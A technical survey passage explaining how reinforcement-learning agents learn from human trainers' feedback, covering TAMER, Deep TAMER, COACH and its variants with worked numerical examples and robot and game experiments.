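Researchers also use the weights differently. The 2009 algorithm compares the feedback with a weighted average of its predictions for the whole window. If two steps each have a weight of 0.5 and predictions of 1.6 and 0.4, the average is 1, so a press of +1 produces no error and the model doesn't change. Deep TAMER compares each step's prediction with the feedback separately, so the same press lowers the first prediction towards 1 and raises the second. Warnell and colleagues think this is closer to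 what trainers mean, but they did not test it on its own. A later version of TAMER adds up each step's share of every press and uses the total as that step's rating. Two quick presses of "good" therefore count for more than one, as Knox and Stone told the people who trained the maze robot. In Deep TAMER, a second press only brings the prediction to +1 sooner.

None of these methods can handle feedback on something the agent hasn't done yet. People give such feedback when, for example, they shout at a child walking towards a busy road, and a window that covers only past actions assigns it to the wrong action. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, built a prototype in which the robot announces its next action aloud while carrying out the current one. The trainer has two extra buttons for approving or rejecting the announced action, so the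 robot can learn to avoid a harmful action without ever taking it. They had not yet tested whether this improves training.

### Training a physical robot

The prototype was for Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels at the MIT Media Lab. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) used the same robot for a fuller test of ordinary TAMER. The paper describes this test as the first time anyone had taught a robot purely through feedback that the trainer gave freely. In an earlier project with a physical robot, the trainer had followed a fixed rule about when to reward the robot.

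Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. A motion-capture system tracked the robot and an object that the trainer could move. The learning algorithm received only two numbers, the object's distance and angle from the robot. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. A third button switched learning on and off, and a fourth stopped the robot.

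To predict a rating, the algorithm found the most similar past situations in which Nexi had taken the same action and averaged their ratings. It used the square root of the number of situations stored for that action, rounded down, so with 30 rated left turns it averaged the five closest. It also shrank each rating towards zero, and shrank it more if the past situation was less like the present one. Without this, one or two early punishments might have stopped Nexi from taking an action in any situation. If several actions had the same predicted rating, the robot repeated its last action.

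Knox and colleagues assumed that trainers gave feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the behaviour they were judging. Each action lasted 1.5 seconds, or 2.5 for a turn. Feedback given half a second into a new action was therefore split equally between that action and the previous one, while feedback given after 0.8 seconds applied entirely to the new one. They chose these long actions because Nexi took time to start moving. The algorithm registered a turn as soon as it sent the command, but the trainer saw the turn slightly later, so with shorter actions more of the feedback would have been assigned to the wrong action.

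The trainer taught five behaviours by changing only the feedback and the way the object moved:

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Minutes with learning on | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, approach it and stop just in front | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
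| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move or turn away if the object is near its back, otherwise stay still | 7.3 | 16.4 |

These were the successful sessions. Nearly all the failures happened because the algorithm's information about the situation didn't match what the trainer saw. Most often, the object had moved out of the cameras' range and the algorithm was still using its last known position, so the trainer was rating Nexi's response to a situation that the algorithm had not detected. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost track of the object, and the trainer then taught the last four behaviours in consecutive sessions.

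Those four took much less time than the first, but the alarm was only one of the changes. By then the trainer also had half a day's more practice and a better teaching strategy. The only trainer was Knox himself, so the study shows that the method can work on a robot but gives little evidence of how well a novice would do. The tasks also suited TAMER. In each, the object's position is almost enough to determine the right action, and the trainer can judge that action without thinking far ahead.

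### Deep TAMER

Nexi's algorithm could compare situations easily because it had only two numbers to work with. The agents that Warnell and colleagues trained to play Bowling received the two most recent screens, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. Earlier versions of TAMER mostly used linear models, which add up weighted features that a researcher has chosen. These models are poorly suited to raw images. A deep neural network can learn its own features but normally needs far more data than a person can supply. A 15-minute training session produced about 1,000 pieces of feedback.

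Warnell and colleagues therefore split the network in two and trained the larger part, the encoder, without any feedback. The encoder compresses the two screens into 100 numbers. To train it, they attached a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the screens from those numbers. Together, the two networks form an autoencoder. They collected screens from a simulated player that pressed buttons at random and adjusted both networks to make the rebuilt screens match the originals. They then discarded the decoder and froze the encoder's 76,035 parameters.

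The trainer's feedback only has to adjust the second part, a small network of roughly 2,000 parameters, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions (move up, move down, bowl and do nothing). Each output is the predicted rating of one action, and feedback changes the network only through the output for the action the agent took. The weakness of this design is that the encoder learns from random play, so it may not represent something important that appears only when the agent plays well. Feedback cannot correct that omission.

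The small network learns by reducing a weighted squared loss,

loss = w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where h is the feedback and w is the delay weight. If the trainer presses +1 and the network had predicted 0.2 for a step inside the window, the loss for that step is 0.013 × 0.64 ≈ 0.008. Steps outside the window have a weight of zero and contribute nothing.

The original TAMER algorithm used each piece of feedback once. Deep TAMER keeps all of it in a feedback replay buffer, together with the steps it might refer to, and learns from it repeatedly. The full procedure at each step is:

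1. Encode the current screens, predict a rating for each action and take the action with the highest prediction.
2. Record the state, the action and the times at which the step began and ended.
3. If new feedback has arrived, find every recent step with a weight above zero, store those steps in the buffer with the feedback, and update the network on them immediately.
4. At every tenth step, draw a random batch of old feedback from the buffer and update the network on that too.

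The immediate update lets the trainer see a response to each press, and the regular updates let the network learn more from feedback already given. Trainers pressed a button about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network received about four updates from new feedback and ten from the buffer.

The buffer never discards feedback, even though trainers may raise their standards over time. Praise for a mediocre throw in the second minute still counts as much in the fourteenth as the trainer's latest feedback. This may matter little in a 15-minute session, but it could matter more in a longer one.

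The Deep TAMER agents ended up playing better than most of their trainers, while agents trained with the linear version on the same images learned nothing useful. Warnell and colleagues attribute this difference to the linear model. That is plausible, but Deep TAMER also changed the loss and added the buffer, and they did not test these changes separately.

Deep TAMER chooses an action by predicting the trainer's rating of each one and comparing the predictions, so it needs a short list of possible actions. A robot joint that can turn by any amount has no such list. For this case, *CREW* (2024) describes a version with a second network that outputs the action directly. The rating model still learns from the trainer's feedback, and training adjusts the second network to raise the predicted rating. The agent also adds a little random noise to each action, so it no longer relies entirely on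 the trainer's punishments to make it try something new. *GUIDE* (2024) uses a similar continuous version as a baseline.

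## How does a critique change the policy directly?

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) updates the policy directly from the trainer's feedback, without modeling the trainer's ratings. Pressing "good" makes the action the agent has just taken more likely, and pressing "bad" makes it less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH for feedback that depends on how the agent has been behaving, as people's feedback did in their virtual-dog experiment.

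An agent that compares predicted ratings, as TAMER does, can switch to a different action as soon as one prediction slightly exceeds another. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) described this problem for agents that compare estimated action values. It proposed adjusting the policy's own parameters instead, so that a small change in them only slightly changes the probability of each action. COACH builds on this result.

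### From the policy gradient to COACH

Write ρ for the agent's performance, the total discounted reward it can expect from the start of the task. To improve, the agent needs to know how ρ changes when it changes its parameters θ. This looks hard to work out, because a new policy changes both what the agent does in each state and which states it reaches. Sutton and colleagues proved that

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

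Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state *s*, with later visits counting for less. The formula has no term for how d(s) changes, so the agent can estimate the gradient from the states it visits.

The formula also adds up over all actions, but the agent can take only one at a time. Multiplying and dividing by π turns the sum into an average over the actions the agent actually takes:

Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a) = Σₐ π(a | s) × [∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)] × Q(s, a)

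If the agent changes θ by α × [∇π / π] × Q after each action, it therefore follows the gradient on average.

The advantage can replace Q because the probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1. Any change that raises some of them lowers the others by the same total, so the values of ∇π add up to zero. Subtracting V(s) from every Q therefore changes the sum by V(s) × 0, which leaves the gradient unchanged.

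MacGlashan and colleagues put the trainer's feedback, *f*, in the place of the advantage:

Δθ = α × [∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)] × f

This is the COACH update, in which the trainer does the critic's job.

### Feedback that follows the advantage

Suppose an agent has three actions in some state, with action values of 0, 1 and 2, and already behaves as well as it can everywhere else, so these values stay fixed. A trainer whose feedback equalled the advantage would give these numbers:

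| What the agent does now | State value V | Feedback for the worst action (Q = 0) | Feedback for the middle action (Q = 1) | Feedback for the best action (Q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Always takes the middle action | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Always takes the best action | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the agent moves gradually from the worst action to the best, taking the best with probability *p*, the advantage of the middle action is 1 − 2p, which falls from +1 to −1. The trainer should therefore switch from praising the middle action to criticising it when the agent takes the best action half the time.

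MacGlashan and colleagues divide the behaviour analysts' advice into three techniques. One is diminishing returns, which means giving less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. In the example, the best action's advantage is 2(1 − p), so it falls from 2 to 1 when the agent takes that action half the time, and to 0.2 when it does so nine times out of ten. Giving less praise saves the trainer effort, and training doesn't need a formal end because the trainer has less and less to correct.

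Differential feedback means giving a larger response to a larger change, such as +2 for jumping straight to the best action and +1 for reaching the middle one. It lets the trainer show which parts of the behaviour matter most. Praising improvement, as the trainer does at first for the middle action, gives the agent a direction to move in even when there are too many possible policies to search and finding the best action by chance might take a long time.

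The idea may also apply to signals other than human feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* argues that any training signal defined relative to the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. Such signals include most forms of intrinsic motivation, such as a bonus for discovering something new, which shrinks as the agent learns.

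### One update by hand

A softmax policy gives each action a number, its preference, and turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

Suppose there are three actions and each has a preference of 0, so each has a probability of 1/3. The agent takes the first action, the trainer presses +1, and the step size α is 0.5.

For a softmax policy, the term ∇π / π is 1 − π(a) for the preference of the action taken and −π(b) for the preference of any other action *b*. The first preference therefore rises by 0.5 × 2/3 × 1 = 1/3, and the other two each fall by 0.5 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/6. The new probability of the first action is

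exp(1/3) / [exp(1/3) + 2 exp(−1/6)] = 1.40 / (1.40 + 1.69) ≈ 0.45

The other two actions drop to about 0.27 each. If the trainer had pressed −1, the first action would have fallen to 0.23 and the others would have risen to 0.38 each.

Pressing +1 twice more for the same action raises its probability to 0.55 and then 0.63. The changes get smaller because 1 − π(a) shrinks. At a probability of 0.9, another +1 raises it only to 0.907, and a −1 lowers it only to 0.893. Under this update, the probability of an action that is already very likely therefore changes slowly, even when the trainer starts to punish it.

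### What the trainer has to get right

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical guarantee. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy reaches a local optimum, which no small change can improve, if the trainer's feedback meets the condition

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

Here E[f] is the average feedback for an action, and v(s) can be any quantity that is the same for every action in that state. The advantage meets the condition with v(s) = V(s), and Q itself meets it with v(s) = 0. The proof by Sutton and colleagues also requires the step size to shrink gradually towards zero, whereas the version of COACH for robots keeps it constant.

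This condition allows for much human error. Because it concerns averages, wrong presses merely add noise if they are as likely to be too high as too low. A trainer can also be too harsh or too kind, as long as the bias is the same for every action in a given state. In the steady condition of the virtual-dog experiment, people punished a step whose advantage was zero. That would not mislead COACH if they would have marked down every other step from that square by the same amount. We can't tell whether they would have, because they saw the dog take only one.

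The trainer needs a good idea of the agent's policy, because both the action value and the advantage depend on it. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the trainer would have to "peer inside" the agent to know its policy. Some evidence suggests that people try to infer the policy from what they see. The observers studied by Hilpert and colleagues distinguished habits ("it is overshooting a lot currently") from occasional slips. But these estimates can be badly wrong. In simulations reported in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), model teachers overestimated how well a learner was doing when it sent them no signals.

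When a trainer misjudges the robot's policy, the harm depends on which part they misjudge. If the trainer overestimates how often the robot already makes the right choice in the current state, every action there gets the same reduction in feedback, which cancels out on average. A mistake about what the robot will do afterward is more serious because it affects the feedback for some actions more than others. For example, a trainer who thinks a robot can already steer through a narrow doorway will praise it for heading that way. If the robot usually gets stuck there, taking a longer route has a higher action value for now, and the praise pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

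Another difficulty is that people have only a few buttons for giving feedback. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, point out that feedback limited to −1, 0 or 1 shows which way to change the policy but not how far. Sometimes even the direction is wrong. Suppose a shortcut is 1 point better than the robot's usual route six times in ten and 5 points worse the other four times. Its average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. A trainer who presses +1 after each good outcome and −1 after each bad one gives average feedback of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so COACH makes the shortcut more likely.

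Recent data confirm that people's ratings are not a fixed function of what they see, but do not establish that the ratings follow the advantage. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analysed ratings that 50 people gave while watching agents learn three games. The same person often rated similar clips very differently, although this was less clear in Bowling than in the other two games, which involved searching for something. Ji and Chen think people reward an agent for trying things early on and later expect it to pursue the goal. That would fit COACH's assumption that ratings follow the advantage. However, their plots do not show when each rating was given, and lapses of attention could produce the same scatter.

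### Real-time COACH

The basic update assumes that the trainer rates each action before the next one begins. The TurtleBot chooses about 30 actions a second, so MacGlashan and colleagues added ways to deal with late and infrequent feedback. At each step, their Real-time COACH algorithm does the following:

1. It chooses an action using the policy and carries it out.
2. It adds up any feedback that has just arrived, which gives *f*.
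3. It updates one or more eligibility traces, which are running records of recent actions. Each trace *e* becomes λe + ∇π / π, where ∇π / π is for the action taken *d* steps earlier.
4. It changes θ by α × f × e, using the trace that the trainer has selected.

The delay *d* accounts for the trainer's reaction time. On the TurtleBot it was 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, so a press did not affect any action more recent than that.

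MacGlashan and colleagues borrowed the idea of adding up button presses from TAMER. It lets a trainer give stronger feedback with only a few buttons, since five quick presses of −1 count as −5. A trainer who did this whenever the shortcut went badly would solve the problem in the earlier example, but few people are likely to be that precise.

The trace lets one press affect several past actions. Its decay rate λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back the effect reaches. For presses of +1 and −1 on the TurtleBot, λ was 0.95. The action taken 0.2 seconds before the press had full weight, one taken 0.8 seconds before had a weight of 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40, and one taken two seconds before had about 0.06. In MacGlashan and colleagues' setup on the same robot, TAMER gave equal weight to all actions taken between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the press and none to any others.

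Trainers sometimes want to praise a long sequence of actions, so Real-time COACH can keep several traces with different decay rates. The TurtleBot had two, and the button the trainer pressed determined which one was used. The +4 button used a trace with λ = 0.9999, in which an action from a minute earlier still had 83 per cent of its original weight. In a session of under two minutes, one press of +4 would therefore reinforce nearly everything the robot had done since the start, including its mistakes.

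If the feedback equals the advantage, an eligibility trace does not change the average update. An agent's later actions are better than its usual behaviour about as much as they are worse, so their advantages average zero whatever it did before. Any credit the trace passes back to an earlier action therefore cancels out over many trials and only adds noise. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) used this fact in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* to prove that a variant of COACH converges when feedback equals the advantage.

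A trace has more effect when a trainer gives feedback differently, for example by praising the robot only when it reaches its goal. The trace then applies the praise to the earlier actions that led there, much as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm does with a reward.

Shah and colleagues found that the original COACH can go wrong when feedback is a reward, because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, an agent can go left to collect 4 points and then 10 more, or go right to collect 10 points immediately. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so going right is better. COACH goes left because it treats the discount factor as 1, which makes left worth 14.

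Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where *t* is the number of steps since the attempt began, and does not let the trace decay. They proved that it converges whether feedback is a reward, an advantage or a label of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The proof for right-or-wrong labels assumes that the agent can keep earning 1 at every step forever, so it does not cover tasks that stop at the goal, where pacing back and forth can earn more than arriving. E-COACH would also be awkward on a robot that makes many decisions a second. With γ = 0.99 and 30 decisions a second, feedback ten seconds into an attempt would have only about 5 per cent of the effect of feedback at the start.

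### Five behaviours on the TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues used the TurtleBot to test whether COACH could cope with fast decisions and noisy camera images. The trainer also couldn't see what the robot's program was detecting. The robot's Kinect camera can also measure depth, but the researchers used only its colour images.

The algorithm learned from a simplified version of each image rather than from the raw pixels. The researchers' code picked out the colours of two objects, a pink ball that the trainer could move and a fixed cylinder with an orange top. For each colour, the code divided the image into an 8-by-8 grid and measured how much of that colour was in each cell. It then compared each amount with three thresholds, which gave a rough idea of distance because a nearby ball fills more of the image. Finally, it reduced each grid to a few numbers by taking the highest value in each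 of several overlapping strips.

The policy was a softmax over five actions. Each action's preference was a weighted sum of these image measurements, plus a term that set how much the robot favoured the action when it saw neither object. Training adjusted the weights and these extra terms. The researchers used the same measurements and settings for every behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the robot had to do |
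|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near |
| Hide | Turn away from the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near |
| Ball following | Drive to the ball |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder |
| Cylinder navigation | Drive to the cylinder |

The trainer taught the first three behaviours by giving feedback as the robot moved. For "alternate", the trainer taught two parts separately. The robot first learned to drive to the ball and turn away when it got close, with only the ball present. It then learned to do the same with only the cylinder present. When both objects were present, turning away from one brought the other into view, so the robot went back and forth between them.

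For cylinder navigation, the trainer used lure training, a method from animal training. The TurtleBot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. When the robot arrived, the trainer pressed +4, which reinforced the whole sequence of turning towards the cylinder, approaching it and stopping. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. This probably worked because both objects had been in view along the way, so the press strengthened the link between seeing the cylinder and driving towards it. The trainer used +4 much like a reward for reaching a goal, rather than as a comment on how the last action compared with the robot's usual behaviour.

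COACH learned each of the five behaviours in under two minutes, or roughly 3,600 decisions. TAMER, using the same image measurements, learned the first three but not "alternate" or cylinder navigation. While learning what to do at the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball, so it drifted off course on the way back. Lure training failed because TAMER cannot reinforce a long sequence of actions with one press.

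These results show that COACH can work on a real robot, but they are qualitative, and the paper gives no success rates. The only trainer was the co-author, who praised good actions less over time. This favored COACH over TAMER, which works better when an action's rating stays the same. A trainer who kept praising good actions in the same way might have found less difference between the two.

The training times also can't be compared directly with those for Nexi, which Knox and colleagues trained using TAMER. Nexi's actions lasted so much longer that it made fewer than 200 decisions in its shortest successful session.

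The robot's algorithm also differed from the one in the convergence proof. MacGlashan and colleagues changed the action preferences directly, without using the policy's gradient, because this made the robot respond faster. In the earlier example with three actions, the direct method adds α × f = 0.5 to the preference of the action taken. Starting from equal probabilities, this raises the action's probability to 0.45, the same as before. But when the action already has a probability of 0.9, a single −1 lowers it to 0.85 instead of 0.893, so the trainer can break a habit more quickly.

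The direct method has the same average effect as the original update if feedback equals the advantage, but it is more sensitive to a trainer who is too generous. If every action gets an extra +1, the extra cancels out on average in the original update, while the direct method strengthens whatever the robot already does most often.

Arumugam and colleagues report that COACH in practice departed from the theory in another way, by always taking the most probable action. The published algorithm chooses actions at random according to their probabilities, and the proof depends on this. But a robot that did so 30 times a second could look erratic, and the trainer would struggle to tell what it was trying to do. Always taking the most probable action makes behaviour easier to judge, but it brings back the sudden switches that policy-gradient methods avoid. In the three-action example, raising one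 action's probability from 0.33 to 0.45 would make the robot choose it every time.

### How TAMER unlearned "stay"

To show how new feedback could make TAMER forget what it had learned, MacGlashan and colleagues tried to teach the TurtleBot to stay still when it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder.

The trainers first showed the robot the ball alone. When it stayed still, they rewarded it with many quick presses, which added up to a large rating. Next, they showed it the cylinder alone and rewarded it for driving forward. When they put both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They praised it with one press, and it drove forward.

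An example with invented numbers shows how praise can have this effect. Suppose that after training, with both objects in view, TAMER predicts a rating of 4 for staying still and 3 for driving forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer presses +1. Under the learning rule that Knox and Stone introduced, the error is 1 − 4 = −3. If the update corrects half of this error, the prediction for staying still falls to 2.5. Driving forward now has the higher predicted rating, so the robot drives forward.

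A trainer who follows the principle of diminishing returns gives weaker praise over time, which causes a problem for TAMER. TAMER treats zero like any other point on the rating scale, so a +1 lowers the predicted rating of an action it had rated 4. Giving no feedback would have caused no harm.

In COACH, positive feedback makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. A press of +1 always strengthens the action it applies to, however much praise that action has already received. If staying still has a probability of 0.9, the update in the three-action example raises it to 0.907, and the robot stays where it is.

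The same property makes too much praise risky. If a trainer keeps pressing +1 for a mediocre action, TAMER's predicted rating for that action levels off at 1, and the agent still chooses an action with a predicted rating of 2. COACH makes the mediocre action more likely with every press, so the agent has fewer chances to try anything better. The trainer has to notice when an action is no longer an improvement and stop praising it.

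## How was the critique method extended to images and continuous movement?

COACH learned quickly on the TurtleBot partly because its designers had already reduced each camera image to a few colour measurements. A raw colour image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers. A policy with a separate weight for each number and each of three actions would have to learn 63,504 weights from a trainer who might press a button fewer than a hundred times in a session.

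The policy can also get stuck. Arumugam and colleagues tried COACH on compressed images from the video game Minecraft, and the agent sometimes favored one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change it. The three-action example in the previous section shows how this can happen. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.6, it takes four presses of −1 to make another action more likely than that one. At 0.9 it takes 17, because the update shrinks as the probability approaches 1. Images may make this worse, because different views share many features, so praise for moving forward in one place can make it more likely everywhere.

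### How Deep COACH works

Arumugam and colleagues designed Deep COACH to deal with both problems. It starts with an encoder that compresses each image to 100 numbers. As in Deep TAMER, the researchers trained the encoder beforehand, without feedback, then froze it. They used 10,000 images the agent collected by acting at random. Feedback trains only the layers that turn the 100 numbers into action probabilities. These layers have at most 30 units each, which leaves a few thousand weights to adjust. Because the encoder never changes, feedback cannot damage it, and a trainer can reuse it for another task in the same world.

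A few thousand weights are still a lot for a hundred presses, so Deep COACH learns from each press many times. At every step it does the following:

1. It encodes the image, takes the most probable action and records that action's probability.
2. If the trainer has just pressed a button, it stores a window of experience, which contains up to ten of the steps since the previous press. The window ends one step before the press, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.
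3. It draws 16 stored windows at random and computes an eligibility trace for each, going through the window from its first action to its last:

   e ← λe + [π_now(a | s) / π_then(a | s)] × [∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)]

4. It multiplies each trace by the feedback *F* that ended its window, averages the results and updates the policy:

   Δθ = α × [average of (F × e) + β∇H]

The decay rate λ was 0.35, so the last action in a window had full weight, the one before it 0.35, and the one before that 0.12. A press therefore mostly affected the last three actions.

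The ratio of probabilities in the third step is an importance ratio. It corrects for the difference between the current policy and the older version that chose the stored actions. If an action's probability was 0.5 when the agent took it and is 0.25 now, the action counts half as much.

*H* is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the term β∇H pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. Arumugam and colleagues set β to 1.5, which makes the pull strong. With three actions and importance ratios of 1, constant praise for one action would raise its probability only to about 0.6, where the praise and the entropy term balance. From there, four presses, rather than 17, can change the agent's behaviour.

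Like COACH on the TurtleBot, Deep COACH departs from the theory by always taking the most probable action, which matters more when the policy spreads probability this evenly across actions. This also makes the importance ratio inexact, because the agent takes that action with probability 1, but the ratio uses the probability the policy assigns to it, which might be 0.5.

Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH keeps early praise for a mediocre action in its buffer after the trainer's standards have risen. In Deep COACH, every replay of that praise makes the action more likely. The importance ratio can change how much the old feedback counts, but not whether it is positive or negative. Unlike COACH, Deep COACH also keeps changing the policy while the trainer is silent.

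### Two tasks in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in a 10-by-10 room with a gold block in the centre. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right, and it learned only from images and the trainer's feedback. They compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER and with the original COACH, which used a linear policy on the same encoded images.

In the goal-navigation task, the agent started at a random position facing the block and had 200 steps to reach it. The researchers ran five trials with each method. After a few attempts, both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER reached the block consistently, though Deep TAMER needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour began to change. COACH reached the block on some attempts but still failed on others.

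The other task was to walk clockwise around the edge of the room without stopping. The researchers ran three trials of 500 steps with each method, recording the agent's distance from the centre and its angle around the room. All three methods learned to keep a fairly steady distance. Deep COACH circled the room regularly, Deep TAMER did so with frequent stops, and COACH followed no regular path. Deep COACH sometimes cut across the middle late in training, after a few updates from old feedback had disrupted what it had learned. It nearly always recovered after a few more updates, but in some trials Deep TAMER never did. Deep TAMER also got stuck turning left and right, which the researchers attribute to overlapping credit windows that assigned the same feedback to both turns.

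Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback presses. In the navigation task, most of the feedback was negative and came early, and the trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved. This pattern fits the idea that feedback follows the advantage, but the evidence is weak because the only trainers were two of the paper's authors, who knew the theory.

The trainers also had the advantage of a game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed, so that each action lasted just over a second, and a practice run before each recorded one. The researchers chose the settings through long but informal tuning. They didn't test the replay buffer, the entropy term and the extra layers separately, so we can't tell which of them made Deep COACH better than COACH. They argued that a programmed reward that favoured the corners and penalised the centre would teach an agent to wait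 in one corner, but they didn't test this or train an agent on any other programmed reward for comparison.

### When an action is a number

A good-or-bad button suits Minecraft's three actions because if turning left is wrong, only two actions remain. But a robot's steering can take any value in a range, such as −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and marking 0.3 as "bad" doesn't show whether the robot should have steered further left or further right.

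COACH can still learn in this setting if the agent varies its actions at random. Suppose the policy has a mean steering value μ and adds noise with standard deviation σ. If it steers at *a* and receives feedback *f*, the COACH update changes the mean by

Δμ = α × f × (a − μ) / σ²

Praise moves the mean μ towards the action a, and criticism moves it away. Suppose the mean is 0.2 and the best value is 0.8. If the robot happens to steer at 0.3 and the trainer presses "bad", the mean moves further from the best value. A trainer who compared the action with the robot's usual behaviour would have praised it, since 0.3 is closer to 0.8 than 0.2 is, but few people could see so small a difference. Always taking the most probable action, as Deep COACH does, would not work here because the robot would always steer at exactly μ. Then a − μ would be zero, and feedback would have no effect on the mean.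 Robot arms add another problem, because one press has to cover several joints.

A finer rating scale helps only with part of this. With *GUIDE*, the trainer moves a mouse over a window to rate the behaviour continuously. The rating shows how good the behaviour is, but not which way to steer. Because the ratings are continuous, the system can assume a constant reaction delay instead of working out which steps each press refers to. *GUIDE* also trains a model of the ratings, which takes over when the trainer stops. Ji and Chen likewise use the ratings to train a reward model, so neither system learns from direct critique alone.

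### Telling the robot which way to change

In another solution, Corrective COACH ("Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans"), the trainer indicates the direction in which to change an action. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar proposed it in 2015, and *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes the algorithm. Despite its name, the method is not a version of the COACH that MacGlashan and colleagues developed, and it uses no advantage, reward or policy gradient.

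For each part of the action, such as steering or speed, the trainer can signal an increase (*h* = 1) or a decrease (*h* = −1). The trainer doesn't say how large the change should be. The algorithm uses a fixed error size *e*, chosen in advance, and treats

target = a + h × e

as the action the robot should have taken. It then adjusts the policy towards that target, as in ordinary supervised learning.

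Suppose the robot steers at 0.2 and the trainer signals "more left". If *e* is 0.5, the target is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The robot moves only part of the way there, by a fraction α of the error. Corrective COACH sets this fraction with a second model, H(s), which predicts the correction the trainer will give in each state:

α = |H(s)| + c

where *c* is a small constant. If the trainer has nearly always asked for more left in this state, H(s) might be −0.8. With *c* = 0.1, α is 0.9 and the steering changes by 0.45, to −0.25. If the trainer has been alternating between left and right, H(s) might be −0.1, and the same signal changes the steering by only 0.1, to 0.1. The steps therefore get smaller as the trainer homes in on a value.

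The trainer only has to see which way the robot is wrong, which takes less skill than showing it what to do. It takes more skill than pressing "bad", because the trainer must understand what each part of the action does. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues made this easier in a simulated racing game by linking the controls (*Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). "Forward" increased acceleration and reduced braking, while "left" also reduced acceleration.

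### Corrections and camera images

The D-COACH method replaced the original linear policy with a neural network and H(s) with a buffer of past corrections. In tests with a simulated trainer, an agent with the buffer learned more from corrections that were wrong 20 per cent of the time than an agent without it learned from perfect corrections.

The racing agent saw only an image of the track from above. After about 75 minutes of corrections from an experienced teacher, it scored 903 on average, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Published scores for agents trained on the game's reward ranged from 343 to 906. Ten people with only about five minutes' practice also trained agents that improved quickly, though more slowly than agents taught by a simulated trainer that made no mistakes.

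D-COACH, like Deep COACH, froze its encoder before the trainer began, so someone first had to collect images to train the encoder. A frozen encoder may also represent unfamiliar scenes badly. In *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) removed the separate image-collection stage by training the encoder and the policy together, using images from the moments when the trainer gave a correction. The algorithm trains the encoder until it reconstructs images well, then freezes it. If the robot reaches an unfamiliar place and the reconstructions get worse, the encoder starts learning again.

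Ten volunteers taught both versions to drive in the racing game and in a simulation of a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The new version cut their teaching time by about 45 per cent in the racing game and by more than 80 per cent with the Duckiebot. Most of the saving came from not having to record images first, since the two versions improved at similar rates once corrections began.

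Learning to reconstruct images was still important. When the researchers removed it and trained the whole network on corrections alone, the racing agent scored less than half as much as the full version after 20 minutes. Corrections contain more information than good-or-bad presses, but they were not enough to teach the network quickly how to interpret an image.

### When old corrections become wrong

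The replay buffer causes a problem similar to the one in Deep COACH. Suppose the best steering value is −0.8. Early in training, the robot steers at 0.2 and the trainer signals "more left", so D-COACH stores −0.3 as the target. Once the robot has learned to steer at −0.7, replaying the old target pulls it back to the right, even though the trainer only asked it to go left.

D-COACH limits the damage by keeping only recent corrections, 1,000 of them in the racing game. But a small buffer makes the network more likely to forget earlier parts of a long task. López Bosque (2021), in *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments*, stored the trainer's signal with the action it referred to, instead of a fixed target. In the example, the buffer would record that 0.2 was too far right, which stays true however much the robot improves. A second network learns from these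 records to predict the trainer's correction for any state and action. During replay, the algorithm uses this network to correct the action the robot would take now.

López Bosque tested the method, BD-COACH, on three simulated robot-arm tasks with a simulated trainer. Replacing relative positions with absolute ones made the tasks harder to learn. D-COACH's success rate fell by around 20 per cent, while BD-COACH's fell by around 5 per cent on two of the tasks. The drawback is that BD-COACH has to train a second network, whose predictions are poor at first.

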